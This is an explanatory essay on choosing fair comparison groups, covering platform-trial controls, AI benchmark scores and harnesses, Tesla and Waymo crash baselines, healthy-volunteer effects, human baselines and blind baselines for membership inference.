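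### Controls from earlier in the same trial

A *platform trial* tests several treatments against a shared control and lets new arms join while it is running. For an arm that joins late, control patients recruited before it joined are *non-concurrent controls*, even though they took part in the same trial under the same protocol. Statisticians disagree about whether to include them when evaluating that arm.

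Suppose that in each of three periods, the trial recruits 100 control patients and tests a different inert treatment on 100 other patients. Ordinary care improves during the trial, so the recovery rate among both control and treated patients rises from 40% in the first period to 50% in the second and 60% in the third.

| Arm joins in | Arm's recovery rate | Rate among all controls so far | False benefit, in points | Standard error, concurrent controls only | Standard error, all controls |
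|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Period 2 | 50% | 45% | 5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Period 3 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

Including all the controls shrinks the third arm's standard error by 1.2 points but adds 10 points of bias. If recovery rates had stayed constant, including them would have made the third comparison as precise as one with 150 patients in each group, without adding bias. *Developing generic templates to shape the future for conducting integrated research platform trials* points out that the later an arm joins, the more statistical power it can gain from earlier controls. But a steady trend also biases these late arms the most, because more of their controls are out of date.

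The trend can come from better care, but *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* also lists changes in the patients, seasonal effects and pandemics as possible causes. If patients become sicker over time, the bias reverses and makes effective late arms look ineffective. An arm that runs for the whole trial avoids this bias as long as the ratio of its patients to control patients stays constant, because both groups then contain the same mix of early and late patients.

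Supporters of using the earlier controls usually want to adjust for time instead of pooling everyone. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes regressions that treat each stretch of the trial with constant allocation ratios as a separate period. Earlier patients then add information about a later comparison only if a treatment arm ran in both periods. If treatment A beat the control by 8 points in period 1 and is still running in period 2, A's current result minus 8 is a second estimate of the control's current result, assuming A's advantage hasn't changed. If A left before treatment B joined, the earlier controls add no information about B's effect unless we assume there was no trend over time.

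*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of the debate, notes that researchers have considered historical controls for rare diseases and for diseases with high mortality, where a randomised control may not be feasible. Historical controls seem reasonable in those cases, but they're harder to justify when concurrent controls are available and the only benefit is a slightly narrower error bar.

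### Copied scores and updated graders

On many AI leaderboards, people test the older model once and compare every later model with that score. This is like a platform trial that recruited all its control patients in the first month.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared the model's scores with those of older and rival models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards rather than OpenAI's own tests. Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that some of the controls' scores kept changing. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead therefore changed from 9.8 points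 to 19.6 and then to 14.6 within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test setup.

An updated grader can produce an apparent improvement without any change in the models. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the old grader catches 90% of them but also flags 6% of the harmless answers. The measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.06 × 95%, or 10.2%. With a new grader that catches the same share of harmful answers but flags only 2% of harmless ones, the measured rate is 6.4%. If the control was scored with the old grader and the arms with the new one, every arm appears to have cut harmful answers by more than a third. The relative error grows as models get safer, because false alarms make up more of the measured rate.

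Rescoring the control along with the arms avoids this. For HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded their answers with GPT-5.4. It used the test's intended procedure and adjusted for length.

The set of tasks may differ too. OpenAI tested computer use on the part of the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark that works without internet access. For Claude Opus 5, it used a score that the benchmark's makers had obtained on the same part, but it gave no score for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had published a result for Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading. A reader who used that result to fill the gap would be comparing scores from two different versions of the benchmark.

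### One model, two harnesses

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over between steps. The harness affects how well any model performs, much as nursing affects how patients fare on any drug.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. Scores depend on how few actions it needs, relative to a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, Sol's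 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, then ran Astra under both its standard harness and one that uses OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
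| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness adds anywhere from 36 to 81 points to the same model's score, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had repeated the mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage.

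To split Astra's 92-point lead over Sol into an effect and a gap, we would need Sol's score on the same games with OpenAI's features. We can estimate it roughly from the July experiment. If the features multiplied Sol's score by as much as they did on the public games, its 7.8% would rise to about 22%. If they added the same 25 points, it would rise to about 33%. The gap would then be roughly 15 to 25 points, leaving an effect of 67 to 77. Under the standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points, so it is far better than Sol at these games on any of these calculations.

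The lead over Opus 5 is much less certain. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness, the software around a model, that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. That harness may help a model more than OpenAI's does, but most of the 70-point difference in the launch table could still come from the harnesses.

The right harness depends on the purpose. ARC Prize now reports results from both, using the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its products. A company choosing a product would probably care more about the result with the developer's features, but it would need that result for every product it is considering.

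### Reading the footnotes

OpenAI disclosed the change of harness in a footnote to Astra's score, but the footnote doesn't give a score for Sol with the same settings. Other notes to the same table disclose differences that could help either side:

| What the note discloses | Test | Who might benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Astra received an extra instruction asking for clean code that is ready to merge | FrontierCode (programming) | Astra |
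| A limit of 300 turns held down Sol's score | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 (hacking) | Astra |
| Fable's scores come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards | ExploitGym (hacking) | Fable |
| Opus 5 stood in when Anthropic's safeguards refused a request to Fable 5.1 | HealthBench Professional (medicine) | Fable |
| The Claude scores reflect three changes to the test | BenchCAD (engineering design) | Unclear |
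| Fable is missing because it refuses most of the questions | LifeSciBench (biology) and two others | Fable, if refusals would count as failures |

A note about the turn limit can matter a lot. Astra scored 39.0% on the recent ExploitBench problems and Sol scored 5.5%, a ratio of about seven. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which roughly halves the ratio. But OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers can't buy for Sol. The 11.5% belongs in the table if the reader wants to know what the old model could do, and the 5.5% if the reader wants to know what the old product did.

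If only one score in a row has a footnote, that footnote is worth checking first, because it often means that only one side received special treatment. The evaluator should also check the benchmark version, the grader's name, any limits on time or turns, and who ran the control. Scores from different versions of the same benchmark may not be comparable.

Notes about the whole table matter too. For example, OpenAI reports the maximum score at any level of reasoning effort. The best of six noisy results tends to be higher than a single result, so a control run only once is at a disadvantage. Archived copies of the page can show whether the control's score has changed since publication, even if no footnote mentions it.

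A table without footnotes is no safer, because most published results leave out at least one basic setting, as Reuel and colleagues found.

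## Checking a reference made of other people: drivers, patients and human baselines

A company can rerun its old model on new prompts, but average drivers, typical patients and hired experts vary in age, skill, circumstances and reasons for taking part. When the control's figure comes from such people, the evaluator has to check how they differ from the people or systems in the arms, apart from the difference being tested.

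Tesla's safety reports compared several arms with one average, that of the United States. From 2018 the carmaker published how far its cars travelled per crash. Until early 2021 it divided the miles into three groups: those driven with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises; those driven without Autopilot but with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking; and those driven with neither.

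| Miles per crash | Autopilot | Active safety features only | Neither | US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2018 | 3.35 million | 1.92 million | 2.02 million | 481,000 |
| January–March 2019 | 2.87 million | 1.76 million | 1.26 million | 436,000 |
| January–March 2021 | 4.19 million | 2.05 million | 978,000 | 484,000 |

The 2018 row draws on *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025), the 2019 row on *Tesla Releases New Safety Report* (Kane, 2019), and the 2021 row on *Tesla Shows Improvement in Q1 Safety Report* (Tesla Motors Club, 2021). The first two entries for cars with neither technology are converted from crash rates in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023).

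All three groups beat the US average every time, including the cars with neither technology. In early 2021 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Autopilot was nearly 10 times safer than the average vehicle. The ratio in the figures is 8.7, which is the product of three factors of about two. Teslas with neither technology went 2.0 times as far between crashes as the average car, Teslas with active safety features went 2.1 times as far as Teslas with neither, and Teslas on Autopilot went 2.0 times as far as Teslas with active safety features.

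The first factor is a population gap, since the technology wasn't running and can't explain it. The gap includes every other difference between Tesla's figures and the national figure, in drivers, cars, roads and the definition of a crash. Tesla later published a similar pair of ratios in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, which puts Autopilot at about 10 times safer than the US average and about 5 times safer than a Tesla without the technology. If both ratios are right, a Tesla without the technology was already about twice as safe as the average car.

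### Definitions, roads and ages

Tesla counted a crash only if an airbag or another active restraint deployed. The national figure was close to the rate of police-reported crashes, many of which are too mild to trigger these restraints. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) shows how much the definition can matter, using a study that recorded about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. They had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, but 668 crashes when all others serious enough to report to the police are included. In early 2021, Teslas driven with only active safety features had 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles, far below 668 but above 27. The 27 is imprecise because it rests on only about nine crashes. Goodall concluded that Tesla's criterion was too unclear for a direct comparison with the public.

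Goodall therefore compared Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually. In a study of a few dozen cars, mostly around Boston, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manually driven miles. In the national study, the crash rate on other roads was 2.01 times the freeway rate.

In early 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate, then 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f is 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9. Americans in the national study drove 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would have been 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The same adjustment barely changes the rate for active safety features alone, from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all eleven quarters, it reduces Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of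 them Autopilot does worse.

Age explains less of the difference. Only 0.7% of the Tesla owners in a 2018 survey were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. But older drivers also crash more than middle-aged ones, and many Tesla owners were older. Adjusting for age raised the Tesla crash rates by about 11%, which is small next to a factor of two. The adjustment raised the rates with and without Autopilot alike, so it affects the comparison with the public but hardly changes the comparison between Teslas.

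In January 2023 Tesla merged its two groups without Autopilot, cars with active safety features and cars without them, and revised its old figures. Goodall found that the merged group's crash rate was close to the old rate for cars with neither technology. That is odd, because drivers leave active safety features on most of the time. In a 2016 survey of cars arriving for service, 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on. In Tesla's original figures for early 2021, cars with active safety features but not Autopilot had twice Autopilot's crash rate. In the revised figures, cars without Autopilot had 4.7 times Autopilot's rate, although Autopilot's rate had changed by less than 10%.

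The ratio of miles per crash with Autopilot to the US average rose to 11.4 in early 2024, then fell to 9.1 by the third quarter of 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Releases Q1 2024 Vehicle Safety Report* (2024) gives 7.63 million miles per crash for Teslas with Autopilot, 955,000 for Teslas without it and 670,000 for the US average. For July to September 2025, Nedelea reports 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and a US average of 702,000, and Collision Repair Mag gives 993,000 for Teslas without Autopilot.

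### Tesla's present comparison groups

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison and reported only on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that also works in towns but still needs an attentive driver. Tesla now separates highways from other roads.

Tesla's new US average divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing by the total miles that Americans drive. Tesla chose tow-away crashes as the closest match to its own "major collisions", but many cars that need a tow have airbags that didn't deploy. Reuters (2026) had a former federal statistician, Marco Benedetti, redo the earlier claim that Teslas on FSD or Autopilot were 10 times safer, counting airbag crashes in both groups. The ratio fell to about three. Benedetti didn't conclude that FSD makes driving three times safer, because other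 differences remained. For example, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers have added features such as automatic braking in the years between.

The split between road types is also less reliable than it looks. Federal data don't divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla applied the ratio of highway to non-highway crashes among its own manually driven cars to the national figure. It estimated the average driver's minor collisions from its own cars in the same way. If other Americans crash in a different pattern, these references won't reflect it.

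Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that Teslas built before 2014 still beat the US average away from highways, even though they lack active safety features. They go 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for the average. Koopman suggests that Tesla's drivers may be better, their surroundings safer or its crash records incomplete. But if airbag crashes are about a third as common as tow-aways, as Benedetti's result implies, the average driver would go roughly 1.5 million miles between airbag crashes, and the old Teslas would be doing worse than average. Both groups' crashes need the same definition before it makes sense to ask why one group of drivers is safer.

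Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct one, and reports it in detail in *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval. The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America in 2025, with totals summed from Tesla's counts.

| | Early Teslas without active safety features | Driven manually, with active safety features | FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
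| Arterial roads | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Urban collector roads | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local access roads | 2.06 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Share of miles on highways | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Across all roads, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manual driving with active safety features. But FSD did a larger share of its driving on highways. With FSD's mix of roads, the manual rate would have been 0.39 instead of 0.51, and FSD would have had 49% fewer major collisions per mile. The road mix accounts for 0.11 of the 0.31 difference in rates, and the other 0.19 is the difference between FSD and manual driving on the same types of road (figures are rounded).

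That remaining difference supports the claim that supervised FSD had fewer major collisions than manual driving on the same class of road, but it doesn't establish that FSD was the cause. Tesla acknowledges that it has not controlled for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres, all of which could influence when a driver switches FSD on. The FSD figures also cover only cars with a recent version of Tesla's computer, and the definition of the manual group doesn't mention this restriction. A crash counts against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.

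The comparison also can't show that the software drives better than a person, because a person was supervising it. As Reuters' experts put it, Tesla is comparing average drivers with other drivers who are using FSD.

Tesla's 2025 counts also put Goodall's 10% average advantage for Autopilot in doubt. Among manually driven Teslas with active safety features, the crash rate off highways was 3.5 times the highway rate. If we use that ratio in Goodall's adjustment instead of 2.01, the advantage becomes a disadvantage of about a third. This shows how sensitive the result is to one borrowed ratio, though it isn't a better estimate, because the road definitions and years don't match.

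*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that by late 2026 the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But Tesla's US figures in IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) give a ratio of 2.5, with 5.5 million miles per major collision using FSD and 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety features. The smaller ratio is the better starting point for someone who already owns a recent Tesla and is deciding whether to use FSD. Outsiders can't easily check either ratio because, as Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to the federal road safety regulator, companies have to report crashes involving automated driving but not the miles driven.

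### Robotaxis: four times or eight times the human rate

For Tesla's robotaxis the problem runs the other way, since the comparison with people makes them look bad. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. How bad that is depends on the human reference:

| Human reference | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Robotaxi rate divided by human rate |
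|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Police-reported crashes | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Unreported crashes could account for the whole difference between the two references. Tesla cites federal estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. About 72% of reported crashes involve only property damage. The true number of crashes would then be 0.72/0.40 + 0.28/0.68, or about 2.2 times the reported number, and people would crash about once every 226,000 miles. That is almost exactly Tesla's figure, although Tesla derived it differently.

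Even a factor of four may exaggerate the gap between the robotaxis and human drivers. The robotaxi tally includes backing into objects at 1 and 2 miles per hour and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Few people would report the two backing collisions, and a car's sensors might not register them. Electrek's list of earlier crashes is less trivial and includes a cyclist, an animal struck at 27 miles per hour and a minor injury. The robotaxis also drove in a city, where crashes are more frequent per mile than on the mix of roads behind the national figures. On the other hand, their human safety monitors may have prevented some crashes.

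The police-report reference covers only crashes that police would record, and Tesla's minor-collision figure covers only impacts hard enough for its sensors to count, so neither supports a claim about every scrape. A fair comparison would require sorting the robotaxi crashes by severity, which is difficult because Tesla redacts the details of its reports.

The later driverless fleet had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, according to Motorhead. That is about one crash every 83,000 miles, which is nearly three times the human rate in Tesla's reference and six times the human rate based on police reports.

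A company can also choose an incident threshold so high that even an average driver might not cross it over the distance reported. In July 2026, Tesla said that its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" means a major collision, the relevant US average is Tesla's figure of one per 505,000 miles away from highways, which gives 0.75 expected collisions over 380,000 miles. An average driver would therefore have a 47% chance (e^−0.75) of having none, so Tesla's record is weak evidence that its robotaxis are safer than average. Federal records list about three driverless crashes a month during the same period.

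### How Waymo matches its human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, builds its reference from human crashes in the cities where it operates. According to Reuters, it adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods where its cars drive, and it compares the same outcomes for its cars and for human drivers, such as airbag deployments or serious injuries. These methods remove several of the largest problems in Tesla's comparison. Waymo also publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Gioino reports that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles.

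Even in the same neighbourhood, people may drive at different hours or in worse weather than Waymo's cars do. They also drive older cars on average, and some are drunk, tired or in their teens. Police records miss some human crashes, while a robotaxi company has to report its own, so the comparison would make Waymo look worse than it is.

In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, a collaboration between Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) tested how much the older cars mattered by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore explained very little of the difference, at least for damage and injuries to others.

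Waymo's reference supports the claim that its cars injure fewer people per mile than the current mix of human drivers would on similar streets. That is probably what a city needs to know to decide whether to allow them. A careful, sober driver choosing between a robotaxi and their own new car needs a different reference, and the robotaxi's advantage would probably be smaller.

We also can't rank the two companies by comparing each with its own human baseline. Koopman lists a factor of 5.9 for FSD and 4.8 for Waymo's airbag crashes, but the FSD figure relies on a much weaker baseline, and every FSD car has a human supervisor.

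### Healthy workers and healthy volunteers

Epidemiologists have dealt with this kind of reference for more than a century. When they compare factory workers with the general population, the workers often die at a lower rate, even in a dangerous industry. This *healthy worker effect* occurs because seriously ill people seldom get hired and workers who become ill tend to leave, while the general population includes everyone who can't work.

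*Low mortality rates in industrial cohort studies due to selection for work and survival in the industry* (Fox and Collier, 1976) studied British men who had worked with vinyl chloride, a chemical that causes liver cancer. In the first five years after the men entered the industry, their death rate was as low as 37% of the rate expected from national figures. The advantage had almost disappeared after 15 years. The paper attributes the low rates to selection, not to any protective effect of vinyl chloride. An investigator who compared several factories with the national death rate could find that they all looked safer than average and miss a real hazard that was smaller than the selection effect.

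Volunteers for medical studies are healthier than average too. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial randomly assigned about 155,000 Americans aged 55 to 74 to screening or usual care. *Evidence of a Healthy Volunteer Effect in the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial* (Pinsky et al., 2007) compared the participants with the US population. Participants died from causes other than the four cancers in the trial's name at 43% of the expected rate, and from cardiovascular disease at 37% of the expected rate.

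Participants in both the screening and usual-care arms had volunteered, and both arms had far lower mortality than the general population. If the researchers had used the national death rate as their control, cancer screening would have seemed to prevent most deaths from heart disease. Participants were better educated, more often married and less likely to smoke. They had also been well enough to enrol, which may be why their death rate rose from 31% of the expected rate in the first year to 48% in the seventh.

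The national rate is still useful as evidence that these volunteers were unusually healthy, which matters to anyone applying the trial's results to other people. But only a comparison between the two arms can show the effect of screening.

Selection continues after people join a study. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, about 15% of those who took at least 80% of their cholesterol drug died within five years, compared with 25% of those who took less. The placebo group had the same pattern, with about 15% and 28%, so the difference is not strong evidence for the drug. People who take their pills reliably must differ in other ways that affect survival. Drivers who choose to use a safety system, or to use it only on easy roads, may differ from other drivers in similar ways.

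### Which humans did the AI beat?

Claims that an AI system has reached "human level" also depend on a human reference population. Its members may be experts or passers-by, may have an hour or a day, may work with or without the internet, and may be paid a flat fee or a bonus. Each of these choices can change the human score without any change in the AI.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI describes its October 2026 study, in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

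Giving physicians reference materials improves on Microsoft's earlier experiment. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues tested 21 practising physicians, mostly in primary care, who could not use search engines, textbooks or language models. They were right about 20% of the time on cases from the same journal, while MAI-DxO reached up to 85.5%. The references may not explain all of the rise from 20% to 36%, since the physicians and cases may not have been comparable, but a doctor without any references is an unrealistic control.

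The choice of cases also matters, because the journal publishes cases that are instructive puzzles. They resemble a set selected for the failures of human doctors. On more typical cases, the system's lead fell from 47 points to 33. A generalist would also normally refer a very hard case to a specialist or discuss it with colleagues. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that the system diagnoses simulated cases more accurately than a generalist working from reference materials. A hospital deciding whether to use the system would need other controls, such as a specialist team or a generalist who already has an ordinary chatbot.

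METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses people to measure how long tasks are rather than how often people succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Most of those people were software, machine learning or security professionals whom METR had hired, and they often had not worked with the particular code before.

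METR checked how much that mattered on tasks from its own code repositories. The hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the repositories' maintainers to fix the same problems. A model that can handle tasks that take the hired programmer five hours may therefore be handling tasks that take a maintainer only 17 minutes to an hour. Both descriptions of the model are correct, but the five-hour figure supports a claim about replacing a capable newcomer, while the maintainer's time supports a claim about replacing the person who wrote the code.

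The gap doesn't invalidate the trend in METR's time horizons. If the same kind of people timed every task, a newer model's horizon can still be several times an older one's. But the gap is a problem for anyone who translates a five-hour horizon into "five hours of an employee's work", because many employees know their own code well.

ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game test from the previous section, uses another kind of reference. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model had beaten the "human action-efficiency baseline" on 96% of levels. The announcement doesn't identify the humans. They were members of the public, a sensible choice for games that are supposed to require no special knowledge. The result supports the claim that Astra learns these games in fewer actions than the human baseline, but it doesn't show how Astra would compare with people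 who play puzzle games for a living, or with the original participants after a week of practice.

A human baseline also depends on how people's results are combined. Suppose that each of ten people has a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others. The average person scores 60%. But if a puzzle counts as "solvable by humans" when at least two of the ten solve it, the human score is 99.8%. A model that scores 80% is well above the first baseline and well below the second, although both come from the same ten people.

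Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and proposed a reporting checklist in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They recommend that researchers first define the human population they want to compare the model with, then sample from it deliberately instead of recruiting whoever is available. People and models should get the same test items, comparable instructions and the same scoring. Researchers should also check that participants made an effort, and report their pay, training, time limits and permitted tools.

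Some differences are reasonable. A person may need a screen and breaks, while a model needs text and a limit on its output. It helps to say whether the difference is part of the claim. A doctor's lack of a search engine is part of the claim "an AI with a search engine beats a doctor without one", but it is a fault in the comparison if the claim is "AI beats doctors".

Wei and colleagues also want error bars on the human score. If ten experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of almost 5 points as an estimate for experts in general. To reduce that error substantially, researchers need to test more experts, because giving the same ten more questions will barely help.

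## Testing whether the groups can be told apart without the thing under test

The checks so far depend on somebody noticing how the control's cases differ from the arms'. An evaluator who has both sets of cases can also look for differences by training a classifier to predict which set each case came from. The classifier sees only the case itself, such as the words in a prompt, and not the model's answers. The evaluator trains it on perhaps 80% of the cases and scores it on the rest, because some combination of words will always fit the training cases by chance.

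A common score is the *AUC*, the probability that the classifier ranks a random case from one set above a random case from the other, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the chatbot example, 60% of the control's prompts and 20% of the arms' prompts were hard. A classifier that could tell only whether a prompt was hard would rank a random pair correctly 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time and tie 44% of the time, so its AUC would be 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

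Some methods under evaluation, such as lie detectors, also tell two groups apart. For these methods, a classifier that uses only the cases serves as a *blind baseline*, a simple predictor that has no access to the model or intervention under test. Researchers often compare detectors with chance, but chance is the right control only if the groups differ in nothing except the property being detected. Suppose every lie in a test set is about politics and every true statement is about geography. Ten detectors that respond only to politics would all get perfect scores. A blind baseline would too, so the detectors' scores are no evidence that any of them can recognise a lie.

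### Guessing what a model was trained on

*Membership inference* means trying to tell if a text or image was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted material, find out whether a model was trained on a test, and check whether a developer has made a model "unlearn" something. To evaluate a method fairly, researchers would train a model on a random part of a dataset and test whether the method can separate that part (the *members*) from the rest (the *non-members*). Developers of large models seldom set aside a random remainder, and many don't disclose their training data. So researchers collect members from sources the model was probably trained on, then look for similar non-members, often from a later date.

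In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight datasets built this way. On all eight, a baseline that never used the model did better than the best published attack method.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline | Cue used by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% | Vocabulary |
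| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Vocabulary |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Words and phrases |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Vocabulary |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% | Years of cited papers |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% | Unusual characters |
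| Gutenberg (old books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% | Formatting of the preface |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are from 2023 or later. Das and colleagues first tried a rule that guesses "member" if the latest date in the text is before 2023. That rule found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%.

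The word classifier had an advantage over many attacks because it learned from labelled examples of both groups. But the date rule needed no training and still beat the best attack on WikiMIA. Some of the other margins, such as 0.799 against 0.796, are too small to show that the baseline is better. Even so, an attack that only ties with a blind baseline gives no evidence that it got any information from the model.

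### Why matching afterwards left a tail

Some of the teams that built these datasets knew about the problem and tried to match the groups. One compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, just before and after the training data ended. Even so, Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from a computer vision conference's paper template. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March.

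LAION-MI takes its non-members from a collection of images with captions in other languages. It translates the captions into English, filters the images for quality, and keeps a subset that is hard to distinguish from the members on average. But a few of the members' captions contain Cyrillic letters or a special kind of space that the translation program couldn't produce. The special space appears in 0.30% of members and in no non-members. Together, such cues let the baseline find 8.9% of members at 1% false positives, where guessing would find 1%. Matching the groups on average left these unusual captions easy to recognise.

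In the Gutenberg dataset, both groups were books published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers added the non-members to the Project Gutenberg website later than the members. At some point between those additions, the site changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Without the preface, the baseline still found 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, so removing the most obvious cue would not have made the groups indistinguishable.

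Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations reveal nothing about whether these models leak their training data. Some attacks may still detect real leakage, but there is evidence that they also exploit dates. Duan and colleagues had earlier found that attacks on one family of models worked better as the time between members and non-members increased. Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers chose the training data at random from a larger pool, so that the rest of the pool can supply the non-members.

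### Running the same method on an unrelated model

A word classifier only approximates an attack, because it may use cues the attack can't use and miss others that it can. Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) use a closer substitute in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*. They try to tell whether a whole table was in the training set of a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They feed the model altered versions of each table, for example with some labels corrupted, and summarise its responses in up to 678 numbers. A classifier then predicts membership from those numbers.

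The blind baseline applies the same procedure to a model trained on none of the tables. Any success with that model must come from differences between the two groups of tables.

| Model under test | AUC on that model | AUC on the blind model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.042 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 |

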